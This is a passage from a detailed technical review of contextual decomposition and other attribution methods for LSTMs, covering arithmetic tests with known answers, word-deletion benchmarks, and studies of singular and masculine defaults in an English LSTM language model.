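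A follow-up, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025), found only a weak version of the pattern in the transformer GPT-2. It calculated interactions by removing words from the input, which avoids CD's rules for gates. Every statistically significant correlation between interaction and grammatical distance in GPT-2 was negative, but the correlations were only between −0.05 and −0.09. In BERT, some were positive and some negative.

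Saphra and Lopez also expected idioms such as "piece of cake" to have high interdependence, because their meaning doesn't follow from the separate words. They didn't test this, but Singhvi and colleagues found stronger interactions within such expressions in both models.

### Short spans before long ones

Saphra and Lopez also studied how an LSTM learns connections between distant words, such as the one between "either" and a later "or". They created a corpus of a million symbols, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. In 1,000 places they inserted an opening symbol, a span of fixed length and a closing symbol. The opening symbol guarantees the closing one, whatever lies between them.

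The spans came from a set of 100. In one version of the corpus, they appeared only between the two symbols. In the other, each span also appeared 1,000 times elsewhere, so the LSTM could memorise it separately.

The LSTM trained on familiar spans learned to predict the closing symbol sooner than the LSTM trained on unfamiliar spans, but only when the test used the same familiar spans. Only the LSTM trained on unfamiliar spans learned to predict the symbol after new random spans. At first glance, this suggests that the LSTM trained on familiar spans memorised whole sequences and never learned the rule.

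CD gave a different result. Saphra and Lopez put only the opening symbol in focus and applied the softmax to the inside part of the logits. By this measure, the LSTM with familiar spans connected the opening symbol to the closing one earlier in training than the other LSTM did, even in tests with new spans. But its prediction depended much more on the span. The probability of the closing symbol rose substantially as they added each further symbol of the span to the focus, and DI between the opening symbol and the span was higher and grew during training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that LSTMs learn short spans first and build longer connections on top of them.

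Saphra and Lopez also discuss a simpler explanation for the faster learning. A predictable span produces small errors during training, so it interferes less with the signal that links the two distant symbols. DI is their main evidence that the LSTM also builds the long connection out of the span. This evidence depends on CD dividing credit correctly, because the LSTM never outputs the softmax of an inside part. The failure on new spans, however, is visible in the LSTM's actual predictions. They caution that real phrases are predictable in ways other than memorisation, so LSTMs may learn differently from natural text.

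## Tests where the right answer is known

Saphra and Lopez knew the rule behind their artificial corpus, but not how much each symbol contributed to the LSTM's prediction. In some tasks we can know both. For example, if a network subtracts one number from another almost without error, we can calculate how much each number contributed and compare that with CD's scores.

Real text doesn't allow such a check. Arras and colleagues point out that when a heat map of a review looks wrong, either the explanation is inaccurate or the network itself made a mistake. A heat map that looks right is not much more reliable. Poerner and colleagues describe a newsgroup post by someone named Kolstad. The person who marked the relevant words skipped the surname, but 11 of its 13 appearances in the dataset are in posts about electronics, so a classifier probably learned to use it. LRP highlighted the name, which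 a comparison with the human labels would count as an error, although LRP was probably right.

### Addition and subtraction with one hidden unit

Arras and colleagues adapted the adding problem, an old exercise for recurrent networks. Each position in a sequence holds a pair of numbers. At two positions, the pair is a relevant number followed by zero. At all other positions, it is zero followed by a distractor. Older versions of the task flag the relevant numbers with markers, but Arras and colleagues left these out because it is unclear how much of the prediction should be attributed to a marker.

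The network outputs the sum $n_a + n_b$ in one task and the difference $n_a - n_b$ in the other, where $n_a$ comes first in the sequence. The numbers have absolute values from 0.5 to 1, and in the addition task they can be negative. The LSTM has a single hidden unit and 17 parameters: four for each gate, four for the candidate update and one output weight. It trains on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 positions, and the test uses 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14. For each task, Arras and colleagues collected 50 networks with a mean squared error below 0.0001. About half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction reached that threshold.

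If the numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, the right credits for subtraction are 0.9 and −0.6, with zero for every distractor. Over many sequences, the correlation between a number and its credit should therefore be +1 for the first number and −1 for the second. The last column shows how much of the total credit, ignoring signs, went to the two relevant numbers.

| Method | Addition, first | Addition, second | Subtraction, first | Subtraction, second | Subtraction, credit on the two numbers |
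|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Gradient times input | 0.99960 | 0.99954 | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Leave one out | 0.99990 | 0.99990 | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| LRP, signal takes all | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| CD | 0.99997 | 0.99997 | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |

CD had the highest correlations on addition but failed on subtraction, where the average correlation for the first number had the wrong sign. Across the 50 networks, the correlations had standard deviations of 0.39 for the first number and 0.29 for the second, so networks that solved the same task equally well got very different CD scores.

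Arras and colleagues also added the two numbers' credits and compared the total with the network's output. For CD on subtraction, the mean squared error was 0.05. Giving both numbers zero credit would have produced an error of about 0.04, because that is the average squared difference between two numbers drawn from this range.

The result for LRP depends on its rule for products. Three other rules, which assign some of the credit to the gate, failed even on addition, with no correlation above 0.52.

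### Why order makes the task harder

A network can add numbers by treating them all the same way, so even a model that ignores order can do it, but subtraction requires treating the second number differently from the first. The LSTM uses the same input weights at every position, so the difference in sign has to come from how each number combines with the state, and the gates control much of that process.

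Arras and colleagues suggest that CD fails because the gates saturate (sit very close to 0 or 1), which makes the linearisation inaccurate, but they did not test this. The shares always add up to the gate's exact value, so any inaccuracy must be in how CD divides that value.

An invented forget gate shows how this could happen. Its intercept is −5, and the phrase and the context each add 10. Either alone would open the gate to 0.993, and together they open it to 1.000. CD's formula gives each of them a share of about 0.50 and the intercept almost nothing. The fraction of the phrase's memory that stays in the inside part is the phrase's share plus the intercept's. About half of the memory therefore moves to the outside part, although the gate has kept all of it.

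CD's rule for cross-terms, which counts every product with a factor from the context as outside, could also be responsible. The network gives the two numbers opposite signs only because of what is in memory when they arrive. When one number is in focus, CD counts much of the joint effect of that number and the memory as outside, just as it keeps the effect of "not" out of the score for "good". If so, part of the failure comes from expecting CD's inside part to include an effect that it excludes by definition.

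Arras and colleagues scored only single positions, but scoring both numbers together as one phrase would help to separate these explanations. If the joint score were close to $n_a - n_b$, the single scores would be wrong mainly because CD leaves out joint effects; otherwise, the division inside the gates would be the likelier cause. The cross-term rule alone seems unlikely to explain why CD spread half the credit over distractors. Whichever explanation is right, someone who relied on CD's scores for single inputs would have misunderstood how these networks use the two numbers.

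Arras and colleagues give a different reason for leave-one-out's trouble with subtraction. Every training sequence contained two relevant numbers, and the networks' output became unreliable when one was missing. Blanking out a distractor is also a problem, because it leaves a pair of zeros, which never occurs in the training sequences. That may be why leave-one-out gave three quarters of the credit to distractors.

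### Do results from tiny networks carry over?

Arras and colleagues present the subtraction task as a necessary but not sufficient test. In a later chapter, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) argue that a method that fails on the smallest possible LSTM is generally less suitable for explaining LSTMs.

In the same chapter, the LRP rule that had passed the arithmetic tasks did worse on them when the LSTM had more memory cells, so passing with one hidden unit does not guarantee passing with ten. The suggested cause is that the larger networks also use their gates to store the numbers, and this rule gives gates no credit.

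It is less clear whether a failure on a one-unit network carries over to larger ones. A one-unit network has to keep its running result and track the order in the same memory entry, while a larger one can use separate entries. CD might do better or worse on larger networks, but the chapter reports CD's results on the arithmetic tasks only for one-unit networks.

The LRP rule, which gives gates no credit, can also fail on a small task where the right answer is known. In a game described in the chapter, an agent collects coins, but they count only after it has picked up a moneybag. A simplified LSTM learned to predict the final reward, using the moneybag to open its input gate for later coins. In the example shown, the LRP rule assigned no credit to picking up the moneybag, while two rules that share credit with the gate did assign it some.

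In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) went further and set the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so there is no doubt about how they work. Two of them decide whether a string contains certain letters in a certain order, such as an "a" somewhere before a "b". One counts letters, and the other steps through the states of a simple automaton. They always give the same answer, but their heat maps were very different. For the automaton network, gradient times input and LRP credited only the last letter when explaining the predicted class.

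All five methods that Hao tested failed on at least one network. Gradient times input had passed the subtraction test, but it gave only zeros for a network that predicts the next closing bracket, because that network is highly saturated. LRP found the matching bracket for the same network.

Hao did not test CD but recommends these networks for evaluating it. One of the experiments could also be used to test the saturation hypothesis. Hao took a network that checks whether a string has more a's than b's, and varied how far its gates were open, from 0.982 to almost exactly 1. LRP gives blank scores when the counts of a's and b's are equal, and the share of test strings with blank scores rose from 0.2% to 99.8%. This result is not direct evidence about CD, because it comes from a numerical weakness of LRP when the memory returns to nearly zero. But running CD on the same series of networks would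 show whether its errors grow with saturation.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) object in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that hand-built and one-unit networks are also unlike the ones people use. They instead planted rules in ordinary classifiers by training them on real datasets, including SST, with added examples in which invented tokens determined the label. A bidirectional LSTM trained on the mixture classified at least 99.8% of a test set with planted tokens correctly, while one trained on the original data got 50%. The first network must therefore have relied on the tokens.

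Under one planted rule, the label is negative if token A comes before token B and positive if B comes first. Bastings and colleagues checked how many of the planted tokens a method placed at the top of its ranking. For the LSTM, gradient times input found every token when a single one determined the label, between 81% and 92% with the ordered pair, and between 35% and 76% when a token counted only if another was also present. A method can therefore be perfect on a simple rule and unreliable on a slightly harder one, even in networks of realistic size. Bastings and colleagues did not test CD, but they suggest testing methods that take interactions into account.

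CD passed a test with a known answer in networks without gates. In *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020) trained three-layer networks to detect whether one frequency in a signal was above its median. Across 500 simulated datasets, CD failed to identify that frequency in 0.4% of cases, compared with 3.6% to 4.2% for three other methods, including integrated gradients. This supports CD's treatment of simple layers, but the networks had none of the products of gates and states that cause trouble in the subtraction task.

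### Deleting words from movie reviews

For a realistic network, Arras and colleagues used a test that does not need a known rule. If a word matters to a prediction, deleting it should change the prediction. They ran this test on their negation experiment's five-class LSTM, which has 46.3% accuracy, using the 1,849 SST test sentences with at least ten words.

They deleted up to three words from each sentence that the LSTM classified correctly, starting with the word that a method rated as most supportive of the correct class, and recorded how far accuracy fell. For misclassified sentences, they started with the word that most opposed the correct class and recorded how far accuracy rose. They scaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and leave-one-out, which rates words by the change in probability, scores 100.

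| Method | Supporting words | Opposing words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| Leave one out, change in logit | 96 | 50 |
| Leave one out, change in probability | 100 | 100 |

For supporting words, the standard deviations were as high as 16 points, so the gap between CD and LRP means little, and Arras and colleagues treat the two as equal. For opposing words, the standard deviations were below 5 points, which makes LRP's 13-point lead more convincing. In the later chapter, Arras and colleagues deleted up to five words and again found that CD did as well as LRP for supporting words.

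CD's success here is consistent with its failure at subtraction. On SST, a logistic regression that ignores word order came within four percentage points of Murdoch and colleagues' LSTM. Most sentiment classification is therefore closer to addition, where CD is nearly perfect. A method could misjudge most of the cases that depend on word order and still do well in this test.

Deletion measures the network's own behaviour, so it doesn't need a linear model or human labels as a standard. But it uses only the ranking of the words, so it would give the same result if all the scores were twice as large. It also doesn't test phrase scores, which are the main reason to use CD.

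The choice of 100 also favours leave-one-out, which ranks words by almost the same operation the test uses, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge. CD's inside part is not meant to measure the effect of removing a word, so a score that fitted CD's definition perfectly could still lose points.

Another problem is that deletion, like leave-one-out, can produce unfamiliar sentences. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes it a formal condition of valid tests of this kind that training covered the altered inputs, a condition that an ordinary sentiment LSTM does not meet.

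Deleting a letter from one of Hao's strings still leaves a valid input. Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until the correct answer changed. With scores from integrated gradients, Hao had to delete 47.5% of the letters for the counting network, close to the best possible 42.7%. The automaton network required deleting 94.9%, hardly better than the 96.1% for random deletion. So even with valid inputs, a good deletion score for one network is weak evidence about another network that gives identical answers.

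### Later deletion tests

CD did worse in a later comparison. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) deleted the top-scoring 20% of words and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. They tested an LSTM with 300 hidden units on SST and on 2,000 longer movie reviews from IMDB. HEDGE, their own method, scores a word by the output when the rest of the text is missing. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for many altered copies of the text, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values in a similar way.

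| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.542 |
| CD | 0.384 | 0.495 |
| Leave one out | 0.441 | 0.630 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.764 |
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.783 |

CD performed worst on IMDB, but KernelSHAP scored lower on SST. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call CD's performance the worst, and they see the result as confirming the criticism by Jin and colleagues that CD's scores depend on context. That explanation is doubtful, because leave-one-out scores depend on context at least as much and did better on both datasets. Chen and colleagues suspect that leave-one-out benefits from its similarity to the test.

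The two deletion studies are hard to reconcile in detail because they differ in the network, the number of deleted words and the measure of change. Arras and colleagues also used their corrected version of the CD code, while Chen and colleagues do not mention a correction. CD still did worse than leave-one-out in both studies, and neither gives a reason to prefer CD for ranking single words.

Researchers still use LSTMs to compare explanation methods. *DeepFaith* (2025) applies ten measures of faithfulness, including deletion, to classifiers of movie reviews and news articles. Its new method ranked first on the reviews but tied with the best existing method on the news, so the ranking again depended on the dataset.

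*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) examines networks that predict how many cycles an engine has left before it fails. Deleting the 20% of inputs that integrated gradients or leave-one-out rated highest changed an LSTM's prediction by about 35 cycles. Deleting the 20% rated highest by a transformer's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each input, changed its prediction by only 13 cycles. All three rankings stayed almost the same when the researchers added a little noise to the data, with a rank correlation of about 0.98, so a stable ranking can still point to the wrong inputs. Retraining the LSTM from a different random start changed the rankings much more, with correlations of 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for leave-one-out.

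## Number and gender in an LSTM language model

After "The boys near the car", a language model should give "greet" a higher score than "greets". Jumelet and colleagues used CD to find what an LSTM bases such choices on. They concluded that singular and masculine are defaults built into the network's weights, and that the network needs explicit evidence from the sentence only to predict a plural verb or the pronoun "she".

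### Products that a verb needs

The 2018 rule is poorly suited to verb agreement. In "The boys near the car greet", the words "near the car" help to preserve and release the subject's number, but the rule counts every product in which they do so as outside the subject's contribution.

Generalised contextual decomposition (GCD) lets the analyst choose which of the fifteen cross-terms count as inside. To measure a phrase's own contribution, Jumelet and colleagues keep the five from the 2018 rule and add three:

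- the context's share of the forget gate times the phrase's old memory
- the context's share of the input gate times the phrase's share of the candidate update
- the product of the two intercepts, but only at words in the phrase

The first two follow the LRP rule that gives the signal all the credit, so a product stays outside when the phrase affects only the gate and the context supplies the signal. The third comes from Singh and colleagues. At a word in the phrase, the inside part of the new memory becomes

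$$\beta_t^c = f_t\odot\beta_{t-1}^c + i_t\odot g_t^\beta + i_t^\beta\odot g_t^b + i_t^b\odot g_t^b$$

At any other word, the last term moves to the outside part.

In the earlier numerical example, the 2018 rule gave an inside part of 0.38. GCD adds the context's share of the input gate times the phrase's share of the candidate, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the product of the two intercepts, 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, which raises the inside part to 0.52. The LSTM still writes 0.18 into memory, so the outside part falls from −0.20 to −0.34.

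The change matters most after the phrase ends, because the whole forget gate now multiplies the phrase's memory. In the earlier example, where the forget gate stays at 0.95 for ten words, the 2018 rule leaves about 6% of the phrase's memory in the inside part. GCD leaves 60%, the same fraction the LSTM keeps.

However, when a later word erases the memory, GCD multiplies the phrase's part by the full forget gate. In "my favorite once", the forget gate falls to 0.2, so the phrase's part of the memory entry drops from 0.52 to 0.10. Under the 2018 rule, it dropped only from 0.38 to 0.27.

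GCD can still lose part of a subject's contribution to the verb. The published formula for the output gate includes only the shares from the phrase and the intercept, although this gate also controls when stored information reaches the output.

### Three ways of computing the score

Jumelet and colleagues compare the full network with three partial scores, which differ in what counts as inside:

- **Subject only.** The subject is in focus, and the products are sorted as described above.
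- **Intercepts only.** No word is in focus, so every word's term goes to the outside part. The network's initial state and the product of the two intercepts at every step count as inside. The sentence can still affect this score through the gates that preserve or erase what is already inside.
- **No intercepts.** The subject is in focus, but every product with an intercept counts as outside. In the numerical example, this leaves 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

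For each setting, they pass the inside part of the last hidden state through the output layer and compare the scores of the two verb forms. Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the correct form scores higher. They include the output layer's intercept for each word in the main results and leave it out in a second set.

### Singular and plural verbs

The network is an English language model that Gulordava and colleagues trained on Wikipedia. It has two LSTM layers with 650 units each and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Jumelet and colleagues also tested a second LSTM language model and describe its results as similar, but they give figures only for the first.

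Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) generated the test sentences for *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They filled fixed templates from short lists of words, so all sentences of one type have the same structure.

| Type of sentence | Full network | Subject only | Intercepts only | No intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
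| "The boy greets" | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| "The boys greet" | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| "The boy near the car greets" | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| "The boys near the cars greet" | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The intercepts alone almost always favour the singular verb, so they give the right answer for nearly every singular subject but the wrong one for most plural subjects. The subject alone is enough to produce the correct verb in every sentence with a plural subject, even where the singular "car" led the full network to choose the wrong verb in 8% of cases. Jumelet and colleagues infer that the network defaults to the singular and needs explicit evidence from the subject to choose a plural verb.

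They found the same asymmetry in the average contribution of each word (the word's score divided by the full logit). A plural subject contributed more to the plural verb than any other word did. A singular subject contributed relatively little to the singular verb, and words without grammatical number also made sizeable contributions to it.

For sentences like "The boy near the car greets", accuracy falls from 99.2% to 93.0% when the score includes only the subject's contribution. Jumelet and colleagues take this to confirm that the prediction depends on information outside the subject. However, the output layer's intercepts could also explain the drop, because they favour plural verb forms on average. The subject-only score includes the full intercept but only part of the rest of the logit, which can offset the intercept in the full network. Without the intercepts, subject-only accuracy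 is 99.7%, so the drop disappears. For "The boy greets", removing them raises subject-only accuracy from 73.3% to 91.3%, which is still below the full network's 100%.

### A default for the rarer form?

Jumelet and colleagues found that the LSTM's weights encode a default for singular verbs, even though the plural verb forms in the test were more than five times as frequent as the singular ones. They call this surprising, since a network might be expected to default to the most common form in its training text.

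It is less surprising given how English verbs work. Lakretz and colleagues point out that "greets" occurs only in the third person singular, while "greet" is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you". Counts of "greet" therefore include "to greet" and "I greet", where the network doesn't have to match the verb to a noun's number. Counting how often each form follows a noun subject would be more relevant, and could favour the singular.

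The two sets of intercepts may also partly offset each other. The output layer adds the same amount to the score of "greet" at every position in every text, so that amount has to reflect all the uses of the word, including the infinitive. The infinitive is unlikely after a noun, so the LSTM layers might need to raise the score of "greets" relative to "greet" there. This would look like a singular default in the gates, although it would be correcting for a plural lean in the output layer. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

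### "He" and "she"

The second experiment concerns pronouns. In "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him", "she" refers to the nun. The network could just as well have predicted "he" after "because", so there is no single correct answer. Jumelet and colleagues instead asked which words had pushed the prediction towards "he" or "she".

They built two sets of sentences from the templates of WinoBias, a collection for studying gender stereotypes. In one set, the words for the two people are explicitly male or female, such as "king", "father" and "bride". In the other, they are gender-neutral job titles that are stereotypically male or female, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Each set has 500 sentences for each of the four combinations of subject and object gender.

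The table shows how often "he" scored higher than "she". The figures in brackets leave out the output layer's intercept.

| Subject, object | Explicit nouns, full network | Explicit nouns, subject only | Jobs, full network | Jobs, subject only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100 | 100 (93.2) | 100 | 100 (100) |
| Male, female | 58.6 | 100 (86.4) | 94.6 | 100 (99.6) |
| Female, male | 37.0 | 29.2 (0.6) | 88.8 | 90.6 (77.4) |
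| Female, female | 1.2 | 77.2 (0.8) | 84.6 | 92.8 (75.6) |

The full network favoured "he" in 1.2% of sentences with two explicitly female nouns, but in 84.6% of sentences with two nouns for stereotypically female jobs. It therefore treats "doctor" almost like a male noun but does not treat "nurse" like a female one. Even without the output layer's intercept, a subject with a stereotypically female job favoured "he" in at least 75% of cases.

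That intercept is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". All else equal, the difference of 1.66 makes "he" about $e^{1.66} \approx 5.3$ times as likely. "He" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text, so this part of the masculine default may reflect little more than how common the two words are. The gates also favour "he". With only the intercepts inside, "he" scored higher than "she" in every sentence of both sets, and in at least 84% of the sentences of each type when the output layer's intercept was left out.

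For pronouns, the default is the more common class, whereas for verbs it was the rarer one. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that a default doesn't depend directly on frequency, but say that confirming this would require testing a wider range of models. The problem with counting "greet" weakens the contrast between pronouns and verbs, because only the pronoun counts compare words with the same grammatical role.

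### Does the network find the right person?

Jumelet and colleagues also argue that the network resolves pronouns successfully. For each noun, they subtracted its relative contribution to "she" from its relative contribution to "he". Male nouns contributed more to "he" and female nouns more to "she", and the effect was stronger for female nouns.

This shows that the network connects pronouns with nouns of the same gender, but not that it identifies whom a pronoun refers to. A simple association would give the same result. If any male noun made "he" more likely, "monk" would contribute to "he" whether or not "he" referred to the monk.

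The measure is also biased towards "she" when the logit for "he" is larger. Suppose a word adds 2 to both logits, which are 10 for "he" and 8 for "she". The word doesn't change how likely one pronoun is relative to the other, but its relative contributions are 0.20 and 0.25, so by this measure it favours "she". This could explain part of the stronger effect for female nouns. Subtracting the two scores without dividing them by the logits would avoid this bias.

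The subject-only scores have a different weakness. For an explicitly female subject, "he" scored higher than "she" in 29.2% of sentences with a male object but in 77.2% with a female object. The subjects are of the same kind in both cases, so the object must have changed their scores. This may be because tanh and the sigmoid flatten out, so that each of two female nouns gets less credit when the other is present. A subject-only score can therefore understate how strongly the subject's gender affects the network.

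### Changing the intercept rule

The conclusions about defaults depend on how much credit the intercepts get. Jumelet and colleagues report results both with the intercept first and with an average over all orders, and the setting without intercepts changed most:

| Type of sentence | Intercept first | All orders | All orders, without the output layer's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets" | 7.7 | 69.7 | 86.3 |
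| "The boys greet" | 65.7 | 100 | 100 |
| "The boy near the car greets" | 14.8 | 72.7 | 88.7 |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 14.3 | 60.5 | 83.5 |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 82.7 | 100 | 100 |
| "The boys near the cars greet" | 81.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

For the same network and sentences, the subject's measured contribution depends on how the decomposition divides credit. In sentences like "The boy greets", the subject gave the singular verb the higher score in only 7.7% of cases with the intercept first. With all orders, the figure was 69.7%, or 86.3% without the output layer's intercept. The 7.7% figure alone would mean that a singular subject carries almost no usable evidence for a singular verb.

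Jumelet and colleagues say that the pattern is unaltered and that a strong preference for plural verbs remains without intercepts. Plural subjects still do better than singular ones, but "strong preference" no longer describes the result well, because the singular subject's own score favours the correct singular verb in most sentences. The revised figures suggest that singular subjects provide evidence for the correct verb, though less reliably than plural subjects.

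The intercept-only results are more stable. For "The boys near the car greet", accuracy is 0% under both rules, and for "The boys near the cars greet" it rises from 0.5% to 7.0%. The largest change is for "The boys greet", from 7.3% to 32.7%. Under either rule, the intercepts bias the prediction towards the singular.

However, these percentages don't show how strongly a score favours one form over the other. A score that favoured the singular by a tiny margin in every sentence would produce the same 0% as one that favoured it by a large margin.

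For pronouns, the subject's score leaned more masculine when the rule changed from intercept first to all orders. In sentences with two explicitly female nouns, the share in which the subject's score favored "he" rose from 50.0% to 77.2%. The basic pattern was the same under both rules.

### A recomputed score is not an intervention

Jumelet and colleagues write that their accuracies show a strong causal relation between plural subjects and verbs. But they ran the network on the whole sentence, divided its final state into two parts and gave the output layer only one of them. All the gates kept their values from the complete sentence. They never ran the network with its intercepts set to zero, or on a sentence without the noun in between.

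The resulting accuracy therefore depends on CD dividing the credit correctly, and CD's failure on the subtraction task shows that it can divide it badly. An intervention instead changes a word or a unit and runs the network to measure the effect. The change may put the network in a state it never normally reaches, but the method doesn't depend on a rule for sharing credit.

The full network's errors provide a first check, without decomposition, on whether the singular is simply the default. The network is more accurate when a plural subject is followed by a singular noun (92.0% for "The boys near the car greet") than when a singular subject is followed by a plural noun (87.2% for "The boy near the cars greets"). A singular default would predict the opposite. Lakretz and colleagues explain the result by frequency, since a network that falls back on how common each word is would tend towards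 the plural form.

In *diagNNose*, Jumelet (2020) ran the same tests on three transformers. BERT and RoBERTa were also more accurate with the plural subject (96.7% versus 93.3%, and 90.6% versus 84.7%). DistilRoBERTa, a smaller network, was less accurate with it (85.3% versus 91.1%), even though it was trained to imitate RoBERTa.

### Disabling the units that carry number

Lakretz and colleagues intervened on the same LSTM by setting each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn. Two units turned out to be essential for agreement across another noun:

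- Without unit 988, accuracy for "The boy near the cars greets" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%.
- Without unit 776, accuracy for "The boys near the car greet" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%.

Removing unit 988 changed accuracy by at most ten percentage points when the subject was plural, as did removing unit 776 when the subject was singular. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call 988 the singular unit and 776 the plural unit.

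The first result shows that the network relies on stored evidence for a singular subject when a plural noun follows it. This contradicts a simple version of the default account, in which the singular needs no evidence and losing the singular unit should do little harm. The default could still matter when nothing in the sentence points to the plural. Consistent with a singular default, losing the singular unit lowered accuracy by less than ten points when both nouns were singular, while losing the plural unit lowered it from 99.0% to 78.3% when both were plural.

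Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, came closer to testing what the network does without information about number. They used the same network and sentences. In one experiment, they replaced the candidate updates at both nouns with their averages over all the sentences and left the rest of the network running. These averages combine singular and plural sentences, so they should carry little information about either noun's number.

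| Type of sentence | Accuracy | Singular verb favoured |
|---|---|---|
| "The boy near the car greets" | 66% | 66% |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 64% | 64% |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 34% | 66% |
| "The boys near the cars greet" | 39% | 61% |

The last column follows from the accuracies, because a wrong answer for a plural subject is a singular verb. The network favoured the singular at nearly the same rate in all four types, so the replacement had removed most of the information about number. This is the most direct evidence for a singular default in this LSTM, but the preference is moderate. The intercept-only scores of Jumelet and colleagues favoured the singular in 93% to 100% of the same sentences, which suggests that these scores overstate how consistently the network defaults to the singular.

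Lu and colleagues suggest the opposite default. They used a method based on integrated gradients to trace the subject's influence through the LSTM, and found that the main route carried a larger share of this influence for singular subjects than for plural ones. They think a plural verb may need less help because plural forms are more frequent. Their accuracies after the replacement do not fit this suggestion.

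They also removed only the influence of the noun in between, which is the closest counterpart to the subject-only score. Accuracy rose from 74% to 94% for a singular subject followed by a plural noun, and from 80% to 92% for a plural subject followed by a singular noun. Their starting accuracies were lower than those Lakretz and colleagues reported for the same network. The gains support the claim that the subject's number determines the verb's number and that the other noun interferes. But accuracy was about the same for singular and plural subjects, whereas with GCD it was 90.3% for singular subjects and 100% for plural ones.

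### The same test in Italian

English is awkward for testing a default because its plural verb form has many other uses. Partly for this reason, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) used Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They took an existing Italian LSTM, trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights, and set between one and ten of the units most important for agreement to zero.

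Average accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun fell to chance when Lakretz and colleagues removed two units, and to about 10% when they removed more. At that point, the networks chose the singular verb about nine times out of ten. The researchers describe this as a default bias towards the singular, and it appeared in all 20 networks.

The noun in between could explain part of the asymmetry, but it cannot explain all of it. LSTMs also have units that track only the most recent noun, which was singular in these sentences. But the same units should push towards the plural when a plural noun follows a singular subject, and accuracy in those sentences was higher, no matter how many units had been removed.

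Another concern, raised by Lu and colleagues, is that zero may not be a neutral value for a unit. If a unit is active for plural subjects and near zero for singular ones, setting it to zero makes the subject look singular. For the question of defaults, though, this is more an explanation than an error, since a default can arise because the network stores "plural" as activity and "singular" as the lack of it.

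The Italian networks provide the best evidence that LSTMs can develop a singular default, and this evidence doesn't depend on how CD divides credit. But Jumelet and colleagues studied a different network, trained on English. They claim that this network relies on its default for ordinary singular sentences when it is intact, whereas the default in the Italian networks appeared when units were missing.

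### Interventions on gender

Lakretz and colleagues repeated the Italian experiment with grammatical gender, using adjectives that must agree with a masculine or feminine subject. With three units removed, accuracy was close to chance for both genders (56% and 52%), and they found no default. This shows that an LSTM can handle gender without a default. It doesn't contradict the masculine default in English, because agreement between an Italian noun and its adjective is a different task from choosing between "he" and "she".

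De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) studied the English LSTM again in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*. Their method searches for a few units, and values to set them to, that reverse one of the network's predictions while changing the others as little as possible. The pronoun sentences had the form "The [occupation] [verb] because". Setting about three units at every word was enough to switch between "he" and "she" in every test sentence, and to switch the number of the verb in 99.3%.

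The values suggest that the network has a signal for "he" as well as for "she". One unit, for example, had to be at 1 for "he" and at −1 for "she", and another needed the opposite values. If "he" were only the absence of a signal for "she", values near zero might have been enough. But De Cao and colleagues looked for values that would overturn a prediction, which may be more extreme than those in ordinary sentences. They did not set the units halfway between the two values and count how often the network preferred "he", which would have tested directly whether "he" is the default.

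For *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained three LSTMs of almost the same design on the same Wikipedia text. They found that a single entry of the word embeddings was enough to distinguish male from female words with about 90% accuracy, compared with about 93% for all entries together. This entry mainly separated female words from all others, while information about male words was spread over the other entries. They consider this consistent with a masculine default, because the network has a dedicated channel for evidence that someone is female.

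Van der Wal and colleagues then removed the main gender direction from the embeddings and measured how strongly the network still associated occupations with "man" or "woman". In the embeddings, this reduced the female associations and slightly increased the male ones. In the network's final hidden states, it mainly reduced the male associations, and they have no explanation for this. So the embeddings affect gender associations later in the network, but their asymmetry does not carry over simply. The experiment measured similarities between sentences, not the choice between "he" and "she".

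Some later models also favor masculine forms in their output. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) tested three transformers that translate from English to Italian, where the word for an occupation often has to be masculine or feminine. Each English sentence contained a pronoun that showed which form was correct. The three models chose the masculine form in 59%, 70% and 72% of cases when "he" referred to someone in a stereotypically female job, but chose the feminine form in only 9%, 24% and 36% of cases when "she" referred to someone in a stereotypically male job.

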